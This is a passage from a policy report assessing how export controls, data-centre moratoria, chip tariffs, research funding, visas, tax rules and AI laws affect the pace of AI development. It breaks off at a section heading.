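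BIS moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and it requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

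It is unclear whether the rule will survive in court. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. BIS had also asked Congress for this power, which suggests it doubted that it already had it.

Calculating a leakage rate from these estimates also requires knowing how much compute China would have had without the controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose it would have had 25 percent of the world total. Controls that nobody evaded would have cut this to 5 percent, but China has about 12.5 percent, so evasion and renting undid 7.5 of the 20 percentage points, a leakage rate of 38 percent. If China would have had only 15 percent, the rate is 75 percent. Both rates are probably too low, because the 5 percent already includes Huawei chips that some buyers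 chose only because they couldn't get Nvidia's best.

The gap in models looks much smaller than the gap in chips. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers learned to use limited chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first controls, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) connects this to more efficient models and software. The seven-month lag doesn't measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers might have lagged anyway, or might have caught up if they could have bought chips freely.

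A delay in training also matters less once a developer publishes its model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a laboratory from releasing the *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. This limit matters if you support chip controls mainly to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but much less if you want fewer large training runs.

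### Whether the controls bind or speed up self-reliance

Supporters of the controls point to how few chips China can make. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used assumptions that favoured Huawei, including output of 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. It still estimated the total computing power of Huawei's chips at only 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Epoch AI put the share at under 4 percent in 2026 and expects it to be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute, another think tank, estimated that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

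Opponents reply that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A former congressman makes this case in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), citing a 1998 law he voted for that placed commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a supply chain without American parts and advertising their satellites as free of American controls. He sees the same thing happening in chips and points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

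Both sets of numbers can be right. At that pace Huawei would ship about 1.1 million accelerators in 2026, well below the 2 million that the Council on Foreign Relations assumed. Huawei's output is growing fast from a low base, but Nvidia's is growing faster. The controls can therefore leave China short of compute for several years while giving its chipmakers a protected market to improve in.

The satellite comparison is also imperfect because the 1998 law restricted a finished product that other countries could learn to build, while the chip controls also cover the machines needed to make the product. A Chinese company that wants to replace Nvidia's chips therefore has to replace ASML's machines too. Self-reliance in chips depends mostly on how long that takes, so the Match Act and the supply of memory matter more to this dispute than the rules on any one Nvidia chip.

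The H200 licences are a small test of whether looser controls would win the market back. If each of the nearly 880,000 approved chips matched an H100, together they would equal about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. But none had shipped by 11 May, almost four months after the licensing rule took effect. The licence conditions may have caused some of the delay, but Mondaq had warned in January that China might not want the chips. If Chinese officials or buyers held back, American policy was no longer the only thing limiting sales, and lifting the controls would not restore the old trade. The controls may still have done harm by pushing China towards self-reliance in the first place.

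### Local votes and moratoria on data centres

A determined town can block a data-centre project, but developers have many other towns to choose from. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand people. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reported that 77 percent of voters across the measures rejected data-centre development.

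Many of the measures were narrower than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) counted at least six places that voted to ban construction. One of the strictest measures, in Kansas, places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, unless voters reverse it. Others were pauses of about 180 days. The most common type capped a site's electrical demand, usually at 25 megawatts.

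For AI, though, such a cap is close to a ban, because it allows ordinary data centres but not the large campuses that frontier developers want. Epoch AI estimates that six of the eight buildings at the Stargate project's campus in Abilene, Texas, total 618 megawatts (cited in Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

Local councils had started passing moratoria on data centres long before the election, and states followed. In July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, created the first statewide moratorium by executive order, in place of a broader one-year pause the legislature had passed. Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* describes the order and a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, which would halt all new data centres until Congress protects the public from the dangers of AI. The local pauses are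 mostly about electricity bills, water and noise.

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, compared more than 300 local moratoria on data centres with the records of individual projects. Developers planned about 21 gigawatts of capacity in places with moratoria, but the firm expected delays to only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts it forecast would come online across the United States in 2027.

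The gap between 21 and 2.3 gigawatts has several causes. A moratorium usually stops a council from accepting new applications but leaves existing approvals alone. It may also expire before a project needs its next permit, or not cover the project's land. Michigan had 45 moratoria that affected essentially no planned capacity, and a Google campus there sits on land already zoned for data processing. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a township adopted a moratorium just before the developer NorthPoint applied for an exception, which delayed local approval until the following year.

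The audit predates the November votes. It counts delays at existing projects, so it misses those that developers never proposed because they expected opposition. It also leaves out projects that moved to another town or state. The firm quotes Archie Hall, a journalist at *The Economist*, who guessed that moratoria affect where companies build data centres more than whether they build them. Two North Carolina legislators made the same prediction in Carolina Journal's *Local data center moratoriums may carry statewide consequences*, naming Virginia and foreign countries as likely destinations. None of the three gave a number.

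### Electricity and the Texas pause

Electricity is harder to replace than land. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* cites the data firm SynMax, which expected only a little over 20 gigawatts of data centers to open in 2027, while a competitor expected 37. SynMax's forecast was lower because developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 of those 37 gigawatts by early August, and a typical project takes 18 months from that point. SynMax named access to electricity as the biggest obstacle, and some of the transformers that power plants need take more than three years to arrive.

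SemiAnalysis disagrees, reporting that buildings for 22 gigawatts were already going up and that site work was under way for the rest. But if SynMax is right, shortages of power and parts will hold back around 15 gigawatts in 2027, more than six times what the moratoria delay. In that case, people who want to change the pace of AI, including those who want it to go faster, would have more effect by working on the speed of grid connections than on zoning.

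A state can stop data centres from connecting to the grid, as Texas did in early August 2026. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to join the main Texas grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs, and halted new connections until the audit was finished. Connection requests totalled 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 percent of them for data centres, while the grid's record demand was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Most of the requests are speculative. The chairman of the state's utility commission said in June that much of the requested demand would never arrive, and a 2025 law makes applicants disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in Texas.

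The pause was also easy to avoid. Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) lists the exemptions: projects under construction with an approved connection, data centres that generate their own power, and parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) suggested that developers in a hurry consider routes that avoided the ERCOT process.

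In September Abbott closed part of this gap by telling the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres as well. The regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, weeks before ERCOT's reports were due, and the first permit appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Nobody has published a count of what was delayed over the three and a half months.

A second pause is likely. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office on 19 January 2027, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stricter rules. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that Texas has 25 gigawatts under construction, 4.6 gigawatts permitted and 90 gigawatts only announced or under early study. A ban on new permits would affect the last group, which matters mostly for capacity after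 2027. Stopping current construction would have a much larger and earlier effect, but an investor who follows Hinojosa's plans expects her to leave permitted projects alone.

None of these estimates measures the effect on the pace of AI progress, but a rough upper limit is easy to calculate. Suppose the 2.3 gigawatts were all for AI, none of the work moved elsewhere, and the compute available to developers fell by the full 6 percent for a year. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier formula, progress would be about 3 percent slower, a delay of about eleven days. The real delay is probably shorter, because developers also have the compute they installed in earlier years. It could be longer if a frontier developer had planned its next big training run at one of the delayed sites.

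### Tariffs on chips

Chip tariffs are a hard case because they are a general trade policy, but they can raise the price of an input that limits AI development, whether or not anyone meant to affect AI.

In January 2026, the day after BIS issued the H200 rule, President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of advanced AI chips. According to Mondaq, the tariff exempts chips meant for the American technology supply chain and applies to those that pass through the country on their way to customers elsewhere, including any H200s that come in for required testing before they go to China. It therefore works much like an export tax, and the rate matches the 25 percent share of China sales that Trump had announced. The tariff should barely change American developers' costs.

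Without the exemption, the same rate could slow progress by about 6 percent, twice the upper limit for the local moratoria. If chips make up half the cost of a data centre and buyers pay the whole tariff, the data centre costs 12.5 percent more, so a fixed budget buys 11 percent less compute. The 6 percent figure follows from an elasticity of 0.5.

Each of these assumptions could be wrong. Nvidia might cut its prices to keep its customers, or developers might spend more. Developers could also build in countries without the tariff, which would change where AI develops more than how fast. A tariff on loose chips might miss those that enter the country inside assembled servers. It helps to read a chip tariff's exemptions before its rate, because a 25 percent tariff that exempts the largest AI companies may slow AI less than a 5 percent tariff that covers them.

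## Research grants, tax rules and immigration

Research grants, tax rules and work visas are mostly indirect AI policy, and someone who accepts the few-levers argument would ignore them. The reply is that general policy decides who gets paid to do research and where they may work, so it can change AI long before anyone orders a chip. (It also decides which research is legal, but that depends on prohibitions rather than budgets.)

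The American version of this arrangement dates from 1945. Brookings' *The end of the endless frontier* recounts how Vannevar Bush, a presidential science adviser, proposed that the federal government pay for most basic science, universities carry it out, and companies turn the results into products. If AI research still works this way, a cut in grants today will leave companies with fewer ideas and fewer trained people in ten years, but the cut matters much less if AI companies now do their own basic research.

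Campaigners for research budgets often quote economic multipliers. Harvard Gazette (2025) cites a nonprofit's estimate that each federal dollar for biomedical research produced $2.56 of economic activity in 2024. Such figures are little help in judging research funding, because spending on roads also produces economic activity. Better evidence comes from cases where research funding changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the science was.

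### When public money disappears

In August 2001 President Bush allowed federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. Researchers could still use private or state money for new lines.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* by counting how often later papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 founding papers in the field. They did the same for 51 founding papers on RNA interference, another breakthrough of the late 1990s, which was not subject to such a policy. Any extra American decline in stem cells was therefore probably due to the policy. American output was 51 percent lower than expected in 2001, 59 percent lower in 2002 and 2003, and 29 percent lower on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer distinguish it from foreign output.

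Private money explains much of the recovery. The top 25 American universities returned almost to normal after 2003, but other institutions recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, had about $50 million in donor support by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from federally funded research. American scientists also worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules, and papers with foreign co-authors fell only in 2001.

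AI has far more private money than stem cell research had, so its best-known laboratories would probably replace lost grants even faster. Stem cell research was a small field. The federal government spent only about $24 million on it in 2005, so a few rich donors could match that amount. The less famous universities are a better guide to how a cut would affect academic AI.

The study can't show whether stem cell research slowed worldwide, because it compares American output with foreign output. It also doesn't cleanly separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty before it. Because papers take six months to a year to appear, much of the 2001 drop must reflect decisions scientists made before Bush announced the policy. The threat of a funding cut may therefore do some of the same damage as an actual cut.

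Babina, He and colleagues, in *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, studied many more fields. They followed about 18,000 people who worked on grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. They looked for narrow fields in which federal funding had temporarily dropped by at least 40 percent, and compared researchers in those fields with researchers whose fields never had such a drop. After a cut:

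- Researchers published about 15 percent fewer papers, and the missing papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited.
- Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80 percent of the average, with the strongest effect among graduate students and recent PhDs.
- Their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled, although the extra patents were less cited and less general.

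Private funding rose by 29 percent in fields that had any, but researchers' total funding still fell by 14 percent. Companies usually claim broad rights to the results of research they fund, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish their results or start a business. Babina and colleagues therefore think the change of funder explains their findings better than the loss of money alone. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Color of Money*, they also found that researchers with a larger share of federal funding were more likely to stay in academia and less likely to join an established company.

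The paper opens with a case close to AI, DARPA's 2004 cut to its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million, partly on the grounds that companies were paying for more university research. But we can learn little about AI from the 15 percent figure, because the publication counts come from PubMed, a biomedical database, and AI researchers publish mostly at computer science conferences. The shift from open to privately owned research probably applies better to AI, since a company that funds AI research has the same reasons to want the rights. That shift matters most to someone who worries about a few companies controlling AI.

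### When a government adds money

A government could also waste money by paying for research that companies would have done anyway. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) tested this using the funding rules of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. Each NIH institute ranks its grant applications by score and funds them from the top until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area with an unusual number just above it gets extra money by luck.

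Between 1980 and 2012, an extra $10 million in government grants for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. This figure accounts for work that companies might have dropped because the government was paying for it. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grants were meant for.

The result shows that public science can increase what companies produce even in an industry that spends heavily on its own research. But NIH paid for 28 percent of American medical research in 2008, a much larger share than the government pays in AI. Drug companies also depend on patents, while AI developers can keep a training method secret, so patents would be a poor measure of AI progress. The spillover between diseases suggests that grants are also hard to target in AI, since money for one use may speed up another.

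*The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines how government-funded research affects privately funded research, using data on industries across rich countries and on individual French companies. Governments may favour industries that are already growing, which would make grants look more effective than they are. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on military needs than on an industry's prospects. They found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research led to roughly 5 percent more privately funded research.

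Applying this ratio directly to AI gives an absurd answer. A 10 percent increase in the earlier federal request of $3.1 billion for AI research would be $310 million. If half of the big four companies' planned capital spending goes to AI, a 5 percent rise in that half would add about $18 billion, or $58 of private money for each added public dollar. The estimate is good evidence that public research doesn't usually push out private research, but its size depends on the government funding a larger share of research than it now does in AI.

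### Defence money and the Lighthill report

Public money paid for a much larger share of AI research when the field began. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory funded ENIAC, the first American digital electronic computer, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In the 1960s, ARPA (now DARPA) funded the leading AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

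Under political pressure, the Pentagon then cut its funding for university research by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and the money never fully returned. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) found that universities ended up with fewer scientists, fewer new PhDs and less research. Young scientists who had relied on Pentagon money were more likely than their peers to leave, often for industry.

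Some of those scientists became more likely to patent, and defence patents that drew on science rose at first in the most affected technologies. Over the long run these patents declined, and the United States lost some of its lead in fields the Pentagon had supported. Someone who checked after a few years might have concluded that the cuts did no harm. Gross and colleagues studied the whole research system, so their results don't show how much AI lost.

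Britain cut funding for AI specifically. The Science Research Council, a public funder, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field. His 1973 report divided it into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. Lighthill saw value in automation and brain models but thought the robot work had not achieved what was promised. One reason was that programs that solved toy problems had far too many possibilities to search in realistic ones. The council reduced its support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few British universities. Large-scale funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort by government and industry in response to Japan's plans for advanced computing.

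Geoffrey Hinton did his doctorate on neural networks at Edinburgh in the 1970s, struggled to find funding in Britain, and left for the United States. In 1987 he moved to Toronto with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives public money. In 2012 his group built an image-recognition program that persuaded companies to invest heavily in neural networks, the method behind today's frontier models.

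The British cuts probably did little to slow AI worldwide, because laboratories elsewhere carried on. They may have affected where the breakthrough happened, although Hinton might have left anyway. The Canadian support is a better argument for public funding. As in Grace's example of penicillin, the money went to a neglected idea when a small amount could keep a research group going. Other groups were also working on neural networks, so without this support the breakthrough might only have been delayed.

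### Where grants still matter

Grants add little to the total money in AI. The four big companies plan to spend about $2 billion a day on capital projects in 2026. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university computer science, has an annual budget of about $9 billion for all its fields, equal to about four and a half days of that spending.

Federal science funding has also become less predictable. In March 2025 the Christian Science Monitor reported that the Trump administration's changes included a near-total freeze on funding. The president then asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget to $3.9 billion for fiscal 2026, one of the steep cuts discussed in *Federal Funding of Academic Research* in Communications of the ACM. Congress rejected most of the cut and approved about $8.75 billion in January 2026. The $4.85 billion difference would fund the four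 companies' building plans for less than three days, but it was more than half of the NSF's budget.

Such sums still matter most clearly in training researchers. Companies compete for people with PhDs but seldom pay for the five or six years it takes to get one. In American computer science, grants cover much of that cost. But a student who starts in 2027 will finish in about 2032, so this funding is worth little to someone who expects the most important decisions about AI before then.

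Universities also lack compute. In 2023 a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. If all of that money went to renting H100 chips at $2.50 an hour, it would keep about 20,000 running. That is roughly a thirtieth of the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. 20,000 chips are far too few to compete with frontier developers, but enough for many academics to study how models work and how their safeguards fail. The NSF began a smaller pilot in 2024, relying partly on computing time donated by companies.

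Testing AI models costs even less. The British government put £100 million into the task force that became its AI Security Institute, while Congress gave the American equivalent about $10 million for its first year. Any large developer could afford this, but testers are less credible when the developer pays them. Governments can also let their testers use classified knowledge about weapons, which companies can't easily provide and which matters when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

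### Paying for safe AI instead of regulating it

In 2010 John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposed that the government fund research to create safe human-level AI instead of trying to regulate its development. According to LessWrong's *Regulation and AI Risk*, he argued that regulation would have to be global to work, but countries might race each other instead. It would also be hard to enforce, because people could do AI research in a garage, without the extensive infrastructure that nuclear weapons require.

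Kaushal and Nolan argued in 2015 that regulation gives a speed advantage to any project willing to get around it. They suggested government funding for projects that meet certain criteria, possibly as an "AI Manhattan Project".

The garage argument has weakened for the same reason as the 2013 argument about home PCs. Scherer argued in 2015 that regulating AI might be possible because governments and large corporations were playing a growing part in it. The worry about a race between countries is still serious, but it also applies to McGinnis's own proposal, since a rival government could fund a faster project with fewer precautions.

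The original Manhattan Project cost around $40 billion in today's money, which the four big companies plan to spend in about three weeks. A government that wanted its own safe project to stay ahead would have to match their spending for years. It could instead attach safety conditions to its funding, but this would give it little influence over developers that don't need the funding.

A more modest version of McGinnis's idea looks much better, in which a government pays for safety research that any developer could use. The field is small enough for public money to make a difference. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Nobody has a reliable total for the world's spending on safety research outside the companies, but if it is $200 million a year, a $40 million programme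 adds a fifth.

A fifth more money may not produce a fifth more progress, for two reasons. Safety researchers may lack experienced colleagues or access to the newest models, rather than money. Progress also depends on developers adopting what the researchers find, which a grant can't force them to do. Developers may not adopt a safeguard that makes a model slower or less useful unless a rule requires it, so funding works better alongside regulation than as a replacement for it.

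### Visas and where researchers work

A visa rule can take effect much faster than a training grant, because it applies to people who are already qualified. The H-1B visa lets American employers hire foreigners for specialised jobs, and the law caps new H-1Bs at about 85,000 a year, with an exemption for universities. Whether a tighter cap slows research depends on what employers do when they can't bring someone in.

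In *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, the Wharton economist Britta Glennon studied American multinationals after the main cap on H-1B visas fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Companies that depended more on the visa hired more people at their foreign branches, especially in China, India and Canada. In later years a lottery decided which applications went forward, so she could also compare companies that won visas with similar ones that lost. For every visa refused, a company hired about 0.4 more people abroad, and the most international companies hired about 0.9 more.

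If the people hired abroad do similar work, this means leakage of 40 to 90 percent for someone who wants to slow AI worldwide. Someone who cares about which country builds AI would count the move abroad as the policy's effect. Glennon studied companies in many industries, so the rate for AI could be different. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, but that also gives a developer more reason to open an office wherever those researchers are allowed to work.

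In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers coming from abroad. The order exempted renewals and foreign students already in the country, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers, as Financial Express' *Trump extends $100K H-1B fee for another year* (2026) explains. In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled the fee illegal, and the government appealed.

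Trump still extended the fee for another year in September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026) reported that the government could not collect it during the appeal. But Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee* (2026) predicted that immigration officials would start charging it at once, arguing that the ruling didn't cover the new proclamation.

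The White House says the original order cut requests for visas processed abroad by nearly 97 percent, and registrations by the largest outsourcing companies by 92 percent. These figures show that employers reacted, but they don't measure how much AI research the country lost. Some employers may have hired people already in the United States, and outsourcing companies do little frontier research. The government also replaced the random lottery with one that favours better-paid jobs, a change the Hindustan Times links to a drop of nearly 40 percent in registrations. The two changes came within months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Some heavy users of the visa are expanding in India, which fits Glennon's findings.

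The fee probably matters little to frontier developers. It comes to about $33,000 a year over an initial three-year visa, which is small next to what they pay leading researchers. But it raises the cost of a university researcher who earns $65,000 by about half. The very best researchers may also qualify for the O-1, a separate visa for people of extraordinary ability.

In August 2026 the administration proposed a $103,265 fee on the capped visas. This could affect AI companies more than the fee already in court because it would also apply to people already in the United States, including foreign students who finish a PhD at an American university and want to join a company. Someone who wants to change the supply of AI researchers should therefore focus more on this proposal.

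### Tax relief for research

Tax rules change the cost of research for every company at once. A 2017 law required companies, starting in 2022, to spread deductions for research done in the United States over five years and for research done abroad over fifteen. In July 2025 Congress let companies deduct domestic research costs immediately again but kept the fifteen-year rule for research abroad.

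The table compares the three treatments for a profitable company that spends $100 on research. It uses the 21 percent federal tax rate and assumes the company values money a year from now 8 percent less than money today.

| Tax treatment | Value today of the tax saved | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|
| American research, deducted at once | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| American research, spread over five years | $17.40 | $82.60 |
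| Foreign research, spread over fifteen years | $12.50 | $87.50 |

The 2025 change made American research about 4 percent cheaper. Economists have often found that research spending rises roughly in proportion as its cost falls, so companies might do about 4 percent more. If all AI spending rose by that much, progress would be about 2 percent faster, using the earlier elasticity of 0.5. By the same calculation, doubling the $3.1 billion federal request for AI research would speed up progress by less than half a percent. So a general tax rule may affect the speed of AI progress more than the government's entire AI research budget does.

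The 2 percent is an upper limit. Much of the money in AI goes on chips and buildings, which have their own tax rules, and a developer without taxable profits gets no immediate benefit. Companies might also spend the savings on higher pay for the same researchers. This is most likely when researchers are scarce, so tax relief would buy more research if visa rules let more researchers into the country.

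The tax rules also discourage companies from moving research abroad when they can't get visas for foreign researchers. Research abroad now costs a company about 11 percent more after tax than equally priced research at home, but salaries in India or Canada can be low enough to make up the difference.

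## Laws on what may be researched, built and released

A scientist who loses a grant can look for another funder, but that doesn't help if the research is illegal. Harvard could continue its stem cell work because President Bush had withdrawn federal money for it but hadn't outlawed it. The power to outlaw research is the second half of the reply to the few-levers argument.

Most laws do something milder than forbid. Suppose a developer expects to earn $100 million from a new model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 billion in damage. A law could affect its decision in five ways:

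- A *ban* removes the option, so the developer gives up the $100 million and its engineers work on something else. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.
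- A *moratorium* is a ban that ends on a date or when a condition is met. The developer has a reason to keep its team together and prepare.
- A *licence* lets the release go ahead once an official approves it. The developer has to show that the model is safe, and it loses money while it waits.
- A *duty to disclose* leaves the decision to the developer but shows outsiders how it decided. It works only if the developer cares how they react.
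- *Liability* makes the developer pay for harm afterwards. The expected damage here is $50 million, so a $20 million safeguard that halves the risk is worth buying. But a company with only $1 billion to lose would save just $5 million in expected payments, so it would skip the safeguard.

Laws can also combine audits with liability rules. California doesn't require AI audits, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that an audit can help reduce a developer's liability under a law from September 2026.

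### Genetics, viruses and personal data

In July 1974 a committee of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other put genes from cancer-causing and other animal viruses into bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists generally followed it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, and recommended that most of the work resume with precautions matched to its risk. The US National Institutes of Health made such precautions a condition of its grants in June 1976.

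The rules pushed some research abroad and some toward methods they didn't cover. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted bacteria to make human insulin took its experiments to a high-security military laboratory in England, because the American rules on human genes were so strict. Its rival Genentech assembled an insulin gene from chemicals, which the strictest rules didn't cover, and made human insulin first. NIH began relaxing its rules that year and exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. The moratorium delayed the riskiest experiments by a year or two, but it left behind safety committees that universities still use. Compliance was probably high because the field was small and most researchers needed NIH money, whereas frontier AI developers don't depend on such funding.

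The US government was more selective in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for *gain-of-function* experiments that scientists could expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted about half. In 2016 NIH also decided that the pause didn't cover some coronavirus experiments it was funding at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, because it didn't expect them to make the viruses more dangerous to people. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. The two laboratories whose bird flu experiments had started the controversy later got permission to resume. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function experiments.

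No one has a good count of how much virus research moved to other countries or funders during the pause. The exemptions, though, show how much a pause depends on its definition of the research it covers. Officials had to predict what an experiment would produce, and a rule against research that might lead to superhuman AI would have the same problem.

The effects of the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), are better documented. It took effect in May 2018 and limits how companies collect and use personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) found that European companies stored 26 percent less data than comparable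 American ones.

Investment fell too. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that the number of venture deals a week in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States. This could overstate the loss, because an investor who switched from a European start-up to an American one would lower the EU count and raise the US count. Some other effects faded quickly. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 percent when the law took effect but had returned to the old level by the end of 2018.

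Privacy law has also delayed AI products in Europe. Italy's regulator made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, until the company added privacy notices and age checks. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU several months late. Meta put off its European AI assistant in June 2024 and released it the following March. In each case, Europeans waited for a product while development continued elsewhere. Privacy law therefore matters much more to someone who wants safeguards for European users than to someone who wants AI to develop more slowly.

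### What the new AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois now have laws for frontier developers, and the EU has rules for *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
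| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Similar, but with registration and a 72-hour deadline for incidents | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same thresholds | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU; more duties for the most powerful | Document the model, summarise its training data and follow copyright law; for the most powerful, also test for serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

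According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the three states define a catastrophic risk in much the same way. It is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

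The laws don't set a minimum level of safety for models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, SB 53 only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer with a weak safety plan can comply by publishing the plan and following it. The Illinois audit has the same limit, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment can't depend on the result.

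California and New York both considered stronger rules before passing laws that mostly require disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what SB 53 left out from SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a way to shut models down, safety measures before training began, and yearly audits. An earlier version of New York's act would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

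The EU has more power to stop a release. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to inspect models and block their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman said in September that the EU could also recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its fines also rise with a developer's revenue. A developer with $50 billion in revenue could owe the EU $1.5 billion for a violation, but New York at most $3 million.

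### What has changed since the laws passed

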